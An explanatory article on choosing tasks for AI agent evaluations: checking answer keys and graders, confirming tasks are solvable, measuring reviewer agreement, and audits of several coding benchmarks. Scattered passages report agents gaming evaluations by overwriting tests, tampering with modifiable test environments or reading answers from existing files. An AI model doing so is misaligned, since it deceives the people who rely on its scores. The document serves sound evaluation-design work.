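# Choosing tasks for studies of AI agents: verified answers, solvability, and the balance of passed and failed cases

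## What a study of agents needs from its tasks

An AI agent is a language model and the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, such as by editing files, running commands or clicking through web pages. To find out how well an agent works, why it fails, or whether a change helps, researchers give it a set of tasks and record which ones it passes. They usually choose the tasks by three criteria: someone has checked the accepted answer, a competent solver could pass the task, and the set includes both tasks the agent reliably passes and tasks it reliably fails. Most of the tasks come from benchmarks, the public collections that developers build to compare agents.

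### A failed task and its possible causes

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks from the histories of real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that the agent must write code that passes new tests for a feature without breaking what already works. The agent does not see the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task built on the OpenLibrary project in which the description called for a single space, but the hidden test accepted only two spaces.

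If an agent fails this task, someone who sees only the word "fail" could explain it in three ways. The agent may have misread the request or written bad code. The task may be at fault, as it is here. Or the agent may have had bad luck and would pass on a second try.

The case also illustrates the terms used here. A *task* consists of the description, the copy of the code in which the agent works, and the criterion of success. A *run* is one attempt from a clean start, and its *trajectory* is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. The *ground truth* is the answer or end state that counts as correct, which in this case is two spaces, even though that looks wrong to someone reading the description. The *grader*, here the hidden test, compares the result of the run with the ground truth and returns pass or fail. A task's *pass rate* is the share of its runs that pass, and its *true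 pass rate* is the share that would pass over unlimited runs, which researchers can only estimate. (*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, uses "trial" for run and "transcript" for trajectory.) A *broken task* has a faulty description, environment, ground truth or grader, so its result does not accurately reflect what the agent did.

An agent's failure on a task may be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same type. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, though nothing changed between runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic, did not remove the spread. One configuration passed 34.4% of the tasks on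 an average single attempt. Over five attempts, it passed 52.9% of them at least once and only 15.5% every time. It therefore passed some attempts and failed others on about 37% of the tasks, and a single failure on one of those is weak evidence that the agent can't solve it.

Repeated runs only help rule out chance. If the true pass rate of a task were 50%, an agent would fail five times in a row about 3% of the time, so five straight failures are unlikely to be bad luck. But an agent that follows the OpenLibrary description will fail every run, however many there are, and its record will look the same as that of an agent that cannot write the feature. Checking the accepted answer and checking that the task can be solved rule out a faulty task. After both checks and the repeated runs, the agent itself is the most likely explanation for the remaining failures.

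Several recent audits sort failures in roughly this way before drawing conclusions from them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) classifies each of 150 recorded failures as an agent failure, a good result rejected by the grader, a broken task, or a case with insufficient evidence. It then diagnoses only the agent failures. The audit performs no new runs, so it could hardly identify bad luck, and it has no category for it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a language model reads the trajectory, the agent's code, the grader's log and the tests before deciding whether the agent or the task is at fault, which suggests that this judgement requires much more evidence than a grade.

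A failure can also have more than one cause. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) instructs auditors to fault the task if its tests require something that its description does not, even when the agent's solution was also wrong for other reasons. The agent is at fault if it misreads a clear requirement or runs out of time because its strategy is inefficient.

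### Three kinds of study

Studies of agents differ in the quantity they estimate, and this decides which tasks are useful to them.

A scoring study estimates how often an agent succeeds, or how several agents rank. If task *i* has true pass rate *pᵢ*, the agent's success rate is the average of *pᵢ* over some population of tasks. A study that explains failures starts from failed runs and estimates how often each cause occurs among them. An intervention study changes the agent, its instructions or its trajectory, and estimates the average of *pᵢ′ − pᵢ*, where *pᵢ′* is the true pass rate after the change. That average equals the share of runs that would have failed but pass because of the change, minus the share that would have passed but fail because of it.

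Even within scoring, a task set can be good for one purpose and poor for another. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a set cannot rank agents if every task is too hard, and that agents soon solve everything in a set if every task is too easy. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) keeps only the tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. This choice is based on Item Response Theory, a statistical model of test questions, in which a task with pass rate *p* gives *p*(1 − *p*) information about ability. This value is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and falls to 0.09 at 90%. The filter removed 44–70% of the tasks and left the rankings largely intact.

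In Ndzomga's tests, reduced task sets predicted agents' rankings much better than their absolute scores. The best rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across the testing methods. The best R², the share of the variation in full scores that the subset predicts, dropped from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents under test ran on unfamiliar software, and to 0.54 under random splits of the agents. A team can therefore use a reduced set to find out which of two agents is better, but should be wary of using it to estimate how often an agent succeeds.

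The 30–70% rule may not carry over to a study of a single agent, because Ndzomga's pass rates are averages over many agents, mostly with one run each. A task with a 50% pass rate may be one that half the agents always pass and the other half always fail, in which case a single agent would pass it either every time or never.

For product development, Anthropic's guide recommends that tests of new abilities start with a low pass rate, which leaves room for improvement, and that tests of existing abilities stay near 100%, so that any decline is easy to see. The second set would suit a study of whether an intervention harms performance. It would be poorly suited to studying whether an intervention can turn failures into passes, or why agents fail, because it contains almost no failures.

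A set of runs that were all graded as failures, such as the 150 trajectories in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, can be used to study why runs fail and how often the grader is wrong to fail them. It cannot be used to measure the success rate or how often the grader passes bad work.

Some interventions need tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) tests whether a successful or failed beginning affects the outcome by starting an agent with part of an earlier run, such as its first two steps or all but its last two. This requires recorded successes and failures by the same agent on the same task, so the experiment uses only tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%. It therefore doesn't show whether a good beginning would let the agent pass a task it otherwise always fails.

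### Task validity and outcome validity

All three kinds of study need tasks whose grades show whether the agent has the capability being tested. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits this requirement into two conditions. *Task validity* holds when an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the capability that the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* holds when the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. Without task validity, an agent may succeed without the capability or be unable to succeed despite having it. Without outcome validity, the grader may pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one.

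Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an incapable agent succeed or an obstacle stops a capable one. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, limits on the number of requests to a site stopped capable agents. Outcome validity fails when the grader passes bad work or rejects good work. Zhu and colleagues describe a plotting library that mishandled missing values. The test covered only data in which both columns had gaps in the same rows, so it passed a fix that still raised an error whenever one column had more gaps than the other. Anthropic reports a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the stored answer was "96.124991…".

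Task validity and outcome validity can be hard to tell apart. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The grader checks mainly that the database has not changed, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. Task validity fails if success means an unchanged database, because the agent succeeded without the capability, while outcome validity fails if success means a proper refusal, because the grader passed a run that did not succeed. Zhu and colleagues use this case to introduce task validity, but their item scores give τ-bench full marks for task validity and count the fault against outcome validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) classifies it as a failure of task validity. The classification hardly matters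 for someone choosing tasks, because the task needs to be repaired or removed either way.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, added a third part on how developers report their results, and applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. By their item scores, only Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, met every applicable item under both conditions. The flaws in WebArena inflated scores by 1.4–5.2%, while an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the tests without doing any of the work.

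The seven-in-ten figure describes only those ten benchmarks, which came from a list of 17 that large AI companies had used or that had won awards. Developers may have repaired some of them since. A flawed benchmark can also contain usable tasks. In OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, but a study could still consider the other 33.

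Four items of the checklist bear directly on the choice of tasks.

| Item | What it asks | Benchmarks that missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T.7 | Has someone verified that the ground truth is correct? | BIRD, WebArena |
| T.8 | Has someone verified that each task is solvable? | BIRD, WebArena |
| T.9 | Does an automatic solver exist that passes every task? | BIRD, WebArena, GAIA, OSWorld |
| T.10 | In the paper's text: did the developers inspect outliers in pilot runs? In the scoring: is the implementation free of exploitable flaws? | SWE-Lancer, WebArena |

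(BIRD contains database queries, and GAIA contains questions for a general assistant.) The last item has two versions. The paper recommends looking for odd results in pilot runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. In UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, the form that developers fill in, the item is about exploitable flaws instead. The published scores follow the form's wording, so they don't show how many developers looked for odd results.

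Inspecting agents' runs can reveal flaws in a task. While revising CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, Zhu and colleagues noticed in mock runs that agents consistently passed one type of attack, in which the agent must trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. The agents could pass without doing this because they could reach the server directly. Fixing this flaw lowered their success rates by 10%.

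A benchmark can earn the points for T.7, T.8 and T.9 and still have tests that reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified received these points because its reference patches come from real fixes by the projects' developers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* later reported that at least 59.4% of the problems in an audited subset, chosen because models often failed them, had tests that reject correct solutions. When a developer's patch passes, it shows that some solution passes, but a different correct solution might still fail. The OpenLibrary task has this problem because a solution written with knowledge of the test can include the two spaces it requires, while an agent working from the description has no way to know about them.

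The checklist is written for people who build benchmarks, but researchers can also apply it to the tasks in their own studies. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a set of machine-learning research problems, even though the set is not meant as a leaderboard. The stated reason is that inflated scores would be mistaken for scientific progress.

### The order of the steps

The work falls into six steps, and the order follows from what each step needs from the one before.

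1. Define the *candidate pool*, meaning all the tasks from which the study will select.
2. Check the ground truth and the grader. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) recommends two controls here: the reference solution should pass and an empty solution should fail.
3. Check that each task is solvable with the information, tools and budget that the agent will have. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) sets a minimum: a known-correct solution and the grader must both run reliably within the benchmark's limits.
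4. Run the unchanged agent several times on every task that is left, and estimate the pass rates. This comes after the checks because it is expensive. In Ndzomga's cost data, one run through 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163, so ten repeats would come to about $1,600. The runs will expose further faults, and those tasks go back to step 2. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) suggests batches of five runs, and asks of each failure whether the task is hard or unfair. Some passes need the same scrutiny, or the broken tasks that let bad work through will all stay in.
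5. Sample from the tasks, now sorted by pass rate, in the proportions that suit the kind of study.
6. Measure, using new runs for the baseline as well as for the intervention. The runs from step 4 decided which tasks got in, so reusing them would count the luck of the selection as part of the result.

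## Checking that the accepted answer and the grader are right

A *false failure* occurs when a grader rejects correct work, and a *false pass* occurs when it accepts wrong work. Most papers call these false negatives and false positives, but some swap the names. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) treats finding an unmet criterion as a positive, so it counts a rejected correct answer as a false positive. Readers should check which convention a paper follows before using its error rates.

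### How a grade goes wrong

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) looks for faults in fifteen older question sets for language models. One arithmetic question describes 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, then asks how many bags there are if there are 28 cookies and 86 candies. The key gives 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag, but the right answer is 14. A wrong key fails everyone who answers correctly and passes anyone who makes the same mistake as its author.

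Tests can also depend on details that the instructions leave out. In an example Anthropic gives from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent has to write a script and isn't told where to save it, but the tests pass only if the script is at a particular path. A grader that contradicts the instructions is worse. In several tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, the agent was instructed to optimise until it reached a stated score, but only scores above it passed. Anthropic reports that this penalised models like Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

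Other tests check too little. KernelBench asks agents to write fast code for graphics processors and compares the output with that of a correct program on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that gaps in this testing inflate the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points. They give the example of ReLU, a function that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the random inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero passes.

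An answer can also go out of date. The answer to a question about a company's latest quarterly revenue changes every three months, so an answer key written in spring will mark a correct agent wrong in autumn. Sometimes the answer stays right but the agent can no longer reach it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, the audit of 150 failed runs, included 23 from AssistantBench, which asks questions about the open web. In five of those 23, the agent had run into obstacles such as a dead search engine or a CAPTCHA. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends dating both the task and its ground truth, so that researchers can tell when to check them again.

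Finally, a grader can reject a correct answer because of its wording. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the desktop benchmark OSWorld. The task is to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. The grader accepts "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", but it failed an agent that wrote "Mount Huashan.jpg".

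Loosening a rigid grader can let wrong work through. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), in which agents rebuild old software, warns against percentage tolerances on criteria where one failure proves that the program is wrong. A tolerance of 5% suits a measured quantity, but not a rule that must always hold.

### How much of the CORE-Bench gain came from grading

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks questions about the results, which the agent should answer by reproducing them. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the hardest version and later 95%, after changes to both the scaffold (the agent's software without the model) and the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 note by the benchmark's developers, reports the effect of each change. Switching from the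 developers' own scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score by 36 points to 78%. Corrections to the grading then raised it by another 17 points to 95%.

Some of the grading errors came from how the developers set the range of accepted answers. They had run every task by hand three times and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should usually fall. The interval's width depends on how much the three runs differ, so on tasks where all three gave the same result, it shrank to a single point and tiny rounding differences counted as errors. Other tasks were so vague that answers based on a valid reading of the question were marked wrong. The developers regraded eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

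The split between 36 and 17 points is uncertain because the developers describe manual regrading only for the runs with Claude Code. The 53-point gap therefore compares a corrected score with an uncorrected one, and some of the failures behind the 42% may also have been false. But the developers noticed that Opus 4.5 with Claude Code often used a correct method they had not expected, so the faulty grading may have lowered scores more with the new scaffold than with the old one. When they built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and these problems were much harder to see.

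### Verifying a task by hand

The steps below combine the practices of several audits.

1. Solve the task with only what the agent receives, and write down the answer before opening the key. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a result, and could pass the task themselves. A reviewer who already knows that the hidden test wants two spaces will find it hard to judge whether the description implied them. Solving from scratch also catches errors that a rerun of the reference cannot. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tasks in which agents apply written rules, traces errors shared by the program that generated the reference answers and the program that replayed them. The two agree with each other and are both wrong.

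2. Compare the answer with the key. If they differ, find out why before changing anything. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends checking first that the key and the grader compute the same quantity, since the fault may lie in the specification, the data or the grading code.

3. Test the grader on near misses as well as on the reference and an empty solution, because almost any grader rejects an empty file.

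4. Have a second reviewer repeat the first three steps without seeing the first reviewer's notes.

5. Compare the two verdicts and settle the disagreements by a rule chosen in advance. The three reviewers of *PaperRepro* (2026), which corrects a benchmark on the reproducibility of social science papers, talked them through. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which corrects a benchmark of data-engineering tasks, used a majority vote. Cui and colleagues kept the original grade whenever their two reviewers disagreed, which makes their count of grading errors a cautious one.

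6. Record the evidence: the passage, file or run that decided the case, the change, and the version of the task it applies to. *PaperRepro* lists its 13 faulty items by number and by type of repair. Six asked about results that the supplied files did not support, three had answers that concerned a different set of results, and four had wrong labels. With a record like this, another team can disagree with one decision without repeating the whole review.

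The third step needs some planning. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets graded by a language model, offers a good method. For each of 109 criteria, the task's author took a correct spreadsheet and made a second copy with one violation that was clear but not easy to spot. The grader judged each of the 218 files three times. It wrongly rejected a correct file in 1 of 327 judgments and wrongly accepted a violation in 11 of 327. These rates come from hand-made examples, and real attempts by agents can contain errors that are less clear-cut.

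In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) test the graders of existing benchmarks before relying on their verdicts. For a programming task, they submit the reference patch, an empty patch, and the reference patch with one of its added lines removed. The grader must accept the reference patch and give the same verdicts in repeated runs. If it also accepts the patch with the line removed, a person reviews the case. On some benchmarks, they also delete one check from the grader to see whether any candidate's verdict changes.

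Variants of the reference are good at exposing false passes but much worse at exposing false failures, because they all take the same approach as the reference. A grader that rejects every other approach would still accept the reference and reject the damaged copies. This is another reason for the reviewer to solve the task independently, since a correct solution that differs from the reference tests whether the grader accepts a different approach.

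These checks take time. People need a median of about 1.6 hours for a task in OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of that benchmark, so two reviewers who each solved 100 tasks would spend about 320 hours in total. A team without that much time could solve a random sample, plus every task on which the agent's results look odd. It should then report how many tasks it checked in full.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

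If two reviewers call nearly every task sound, they will agree most of the time even if neither looks closely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *pₒ* be the share of items on which they agree, and let *a* and *b* be the shares that the first and second reviewer call faulty. If they made their judgements independently, they would agree on a share *pₑ* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is then

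κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

In Cui and colleagues' review of OSWorld-Verified, for example, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 55.9% of 361 tasks, leaving about 159 failures. Two reviewers checked these and found 37 and 35 false failures, with 34 in common. They disagreed on four runs and agreed on about 155, or 97.5%. They would have agreed on about 65% by chance, because both upheld most of the failures. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.93. Cui and colleagues instead report a Jaccard coefficient of 89.5%, which is the 34 shared cases divided by the 38 that at least one reviewer marked.

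Reviewers can agree on most runs even when their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, is weak. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two groups of people gave the same verdict on 85.6% of 104 runs, but kappa was only 0.59. People and language models agreed on 76.0–81.7% of the runs, with kappas of 0.19 to 0.32. The set was unusually hard, since it contained every run on which the two models had disagreed. Reviewers also differed widely on how many of these failures were the fault of the grader or the task, with one model putting the share at 7.7% and one of the human groups putting it at 20.2%.

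Cohen's kappa is suitable only when the same two reviewers label every item. Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa when each item gets the same number of reviewers but not always the same people, and Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing or the number of reviewers varies. He suggests a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. The 0.80 threshold is his own proposal rather than a fixed rule. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that he surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

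Reviewers can agree by any measure and still be wrong. For example, two people who first studied the same flawed reference solution may agree perfectly about a task that neither could have solved from its description.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the programming benchmark with the two-space test. An automatic filter checked the instructions, models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 tasks then went through two separate reviews.

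In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to the code and the environment. They could run tests and look at how models had failed, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from gaps that nearby code would fill. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. By this review's count, 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

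Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. OpenAI trained them on the benchmark's goals, the types of fault and the edge cases. They formed a first opinion from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis or the agents' transcripts. They gave each task a label and a severity rating, and sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. They judged 249 tasks, or 34.1%, to be broken. OpenAI estimates from the two counts that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

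The reviewers sorted the faults into four types: tests that require details the prompt doesn't specify, prompts that omit requirements, tests that cover too little, and prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases for the categories that the agent-assisted review assigned. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and some overlap would occur by chance because there were five engineers and each could choose several labels. The audit is therefore better evidence that many tasks are broken than of what is wrong with each one.

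The engineers' count of broken tasks also depends on a threshold. "Not broken" wasn't the most common human label for any of the 286 tasks, but only 249 were counted as broken, so OpenAI must have required more than that to count a task. A looser rule could have produced a higher count.

The engineers reviewed only the tasks that a filter had flagged. The percentages treat the other 445 as sound, but nobody knows how many faults the filter missed. The engineers also knew that each task had been flagged, and they saw the reference solution before judging the task. Seeing the solution may have made missing requirements seem obvious, which would lower the count of faulty tasks, while knowing about the flag may have encouraged them to find fault, which would raise it. Including some unflagged tasks without identifying them would have measured both the filter's misses and the engineers' bias.

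### What models find and miss

Language models can reduce the number of questions that people must read in a large audit. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several models and read every question that at least one of them got wrong. Good models' answers tend to differ from the key when the key is wrong, and from each other when the question is unclear. Across the fourteen text benchmarks, their published counts show 310 poorly written questions and 26 wrong answer keys among 3,062 questions. These are single questions, not agent tasks, but the ratio suggests that checking only the key will miss most of the faulty questions.

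An agent can also check an answer key by searching for an interpretation that would make it correct. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, an agent tried to write database queries that reproduced the stored values. For 30 columns, it reported that no interpretation gave a perfect match, and a separate validation confirmed that the stored values were wrong. The revised benchmark omits those columns.

This approach can miss flawed questions, as Vendrow and colleagues point out. If every model reads an ambiguous question the way its author did, the question isn't flagged, so the reported counts are lower bounds. Models can also share a mistake. If they agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a reason to check the key, but only a person or an independent calculation can show that the key is wrong.

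Models also need the right evidence. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* removed the screenshots from the trajectories, and the number of false failures found fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the agent-assisted review identified weak tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. To see that a test is weak, a reviewer has to imagine wrong code that would pass it. An overly strict test is easier to notice because it produces a failed run that contains good work.

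Many audits read only failures, so they find only errors that lower the score. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) describes finding false failures by reading about 60 runs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 24 false failures and 2 false passes among 28 grader defects. These counts do not establish that graders are nearly always too strict. That conclusion has better support on OSWorld-Verified, where Cui and colleagues also read every passed run and found no false passes. CORE-Bench provides evidence against it. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues returned to that benchmark in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), using a language model to search both passed and failed runs. The model checked whether the agent had in fact solved the task in each failed run, and whether it had really reproduced the paper and made the right calculation in each passed run. It also searched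 all runs for answers the agent could have read from an existing file without running any code.

People then read all the failures and everything the model had flagged. They found 15 errors in the tasks, including wrong answers, bad questions and grading faults, and 20 tasks with shortcuts. The benchmark had only 45 tasks, and problems had already turned up in nine of them during the earlier correction. Nadgir and colleagues don't claim to have found every fault. The model searches only for behaviours someone describes to it, people have to check its flags, and some faults appear only when a particular agent triggers them.

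### What grading errors do to a comparison

Suppose a fraction *s* of an agent's runs produce correct work. The grader passes correct work with probability *q* and wrong work with probability *r*. The measured success rate is

*m* = *qs* + *r*(1 − *s*) = *r* + (*q* − *r*)*s*.

Now compare two arms of a study, one with the original agent and one with an intervention. If their true success rates are *s₀* and *s₁*, the true gain is *D* = *s₁* − *s₀*. With the same *q* and *r* in both arms, the lone *r* cancels and the measured gain is

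*m₁* − *m₀* = (*q* − *r*)*D*.

With *q* = 0.85 and *r* = 0.05, a true gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 8. For example, an improvement from 40% to 50% appears as one from 37% to 45%. Detecting 8 points as reliably as 10 takes about (10/8)² ≈ 1.6 times as many runs.

These numbers are realistic. On OSWorld-Verified, the grader passed about 202 of the runs by Cui and colleagues' agent, and their reviewers agreed that it should have passed another 34, so *q* was about 202/236, or 0.86. They found no false passes, which puts *r* near zero. The 34 successful runs made up about 21% of the recorded failures and would have been wasted cases in a study of why this agent fails.

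A team that knows *q* and *r* can estimate the true gain by dividing the measured gain by (*q* − *r*). Dividing magnifies the random error by the same factor, so it doesn't recover the lost precision. The estimate also relies on grading errors being unrelated to which tasks the intervention improves. If the intervention helps mainly on tasks whose graders reject all correct work, the measured gain will be close to zero, even if the average *q* is high.

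The error can also differ between the arms. If the intervention changes *q* by Δ*q* and *r* by Δ*r*, the measured gain becomes

(*q* − *r*)*D* + *s₁*Δ*q* + (1 − *s₁*)Δ*r*,

where *q* and *r* are the values for the original agent. Suppose half of the work is correct in both arms, so there is no true gain, but a new prompt makes the agent format its answers the way the grader likes. If *q* rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the study reports a gain of 5 points. The opposite can happen too. Let the true success rate rise from 50% to 60%, while the improved agent uses methods that the grader's author did not foresee and *q* falls to 0.70. The measured rate goes from 45% to 44%, and a real 10-point gain looks like a small loss.

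Interventions can easily have such effects. One OSWorld-Verified task asks the agent to change Chrome's language to Korean, and the grader failed an agent that did it with shell commands. Giving an agent a shell could therefore lower *q* on that task. On METR's threshold tasks, a change that made an agent follow instructions more closely would have looked harmful. An intervention can also raise *r*. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in an environment the agent could modify. A change that made an agent more likely to tamper with tests would look like a large improvement.

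Even a fair format rule can distort a comparison. On *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology, Claude Opus 5 ranked seventh with a score of 0.406, largely because it broke the output format on three tasks, in one case by replacing the required column names with its own. When those tasks were left out for every model, it ranked second with 0.455, just behind GPT 5.6 Sol at 0.458. The instructions had specified the formats, so these were real failures to follow instructions. But a study of how well agents analyse biological data should record them separately. Otherwise, a reminder about column names could appear to improve an agent's analysis.

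A team can check whether the errors differ between arms by drawing passed and failed runs from both, hiding which arm each came from, and having the same reviewers regrade them. Weighting the results by each arm's number of passes and failures then gives separate estimates of *q* and *r* for the two arms. If the team repairs the grader after this review, it should use the repaired grader on the old runs as well as the new ones.

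## Showing that a task can be solved, and why failed tasks are often broken

A task can have a correct answer key and still be impossible, because a solver also needs the right information and tools, enough time and a working environment. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* describes a task written for Terminal-Bench 3, a new version of the command-line benchmark, that had a 0% pass rate over 18 attempts. Every attempt ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any real work. Checking the answer would not have revealed this.

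### Solvable by whom, and with what budget

People who contributed tasks to Terminal-Bench 2.0 set the memory, processor and time limits according to what they had used themselves, and some of these limits were too tight. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit that led to repairs in 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight of the 28 had problems with the environment or its limits. In some tasks, even the reference solution or the grader reached the memory or disk limit.

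Time limits affected far more runs. On the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed runs ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard one. The gap closed when both scaffolds had up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. With more time, the same model could therefore solve many tasks that had looked too hard for it with the slower Terminus-2.

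More time doesn't always help. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tests changes to a coding agent built on a small model. The time limit stopped only 0.4% of that agent's unsuccessful runs, and in 93% of them the agent submitted code that failed the tests. It therefore helps to check how failed runs ended before raising a limit.

Under a tight time limit, an intervention that only makes the agent faster will turn some timeouts into passes, and the result will look the same as if the agent had learned to do something new. Repeating the comparison with a longer limit would separate gains in speed from gains in ability.

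Solvability can even depend on the scaffold. The AI company Z.ai found that Terminal-Bench 2.0's environments lacked a small software package, and Claude Code crashed without it. According to Z.ai, fixing the environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9% without any change to the instructions. A team that adopts a task from a benchmark should therefore test it with the scaffold, tools and limits of its own study, even if agents in other setups pass it.

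Where a limit in Terminal-Bench was too tight, the repairs raised it to at least 1.5 times the time, memory or processors that the reference solution and grader had needed. This margin keeps correct work from failing because a machine is slightly slow. It is best treated as a minimum, because a reference solution doesn't have to explore the files or try ideas that don't work, and someone who starts from the description may need much more than 1.5 times its running time.

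### Evidence that a task is solvable

A passing reference solution is the weakest of three common kinds of evidence that a task can be solved. A person solving the task under the agent's conditions is stronger evidence, and an agent solving it without cheating is the most direct.

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable. But the person who wrote the solution may have known something that the agent doesn't, like the two spaces in the OpenLibrary task. *Good Benchmarks* warns about solutions that just state the answer, such as one for an encryption task that already contains the key. That solution would pass, and an empty attempt would fail, even if nobody could recover the key from the files provided. A better reference solution follows the steps a solver would have to take.

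A reference solution can also stop working. Twelve of the 28 repaired tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had broken or changed because they relied on software packages, websites or other things outside the task. Language models that audited the benchmark often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, but rerunning the reference solution exposed it. Researchers should rerun the solution in the study's own environment shortly before the experiment, and more than once if the task involves any randomness. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* counts 78 tasks that no agent had passed but whose reference solution had worked. For 53 of them, only one run of that solution was recorded.

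If a person solves the task using only the agent's instructions, tools and files, this also shows that the agent has enough information. METR's time-horizon research comes close to this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes its 228 tasks, which people and AI agents attempted in a shared setup, typically with about four timed human attempts per task. A person checking a task this way must not have seen the solution and should work within the agent's limits, or at least record how much longer they needed.

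A person's failure is much harder to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's account of an earlier version of this research, reports that many people failed because they lacked the expertise or gave up for unclear reasons. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, but their success rate had already fallen to about half on tasks of around 1.5 hours, which METR attributes largely to its payment scheme. Some failures may still have pointed to a fault in the task, such as a need to guess. Asking people why they stopped helps tell these cases apart.

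An agent's success shows that a solver of the relevant type can pass with the tools and time available. *SearchArt* (2026), a method from Huawei Cloud for training agents to search the web, uses such successes to check machine-written questions. A baseline model first tries each question several times without any tools. If it is ever right, the question is probably too easy, and *SearchArt* removes it or gives it lower priority. The same model then tries several times with web search, and a single correct answer suggests that the question and the stored answer match. Questions it gets right in at most half of these attempts have priority for the next stage, in which a stronger agent tries them. *SearchArt* keeps a question if the stronger agent succeeds at least once and otherwise discards it, because no attempt at this stage has shown that it can be answered.

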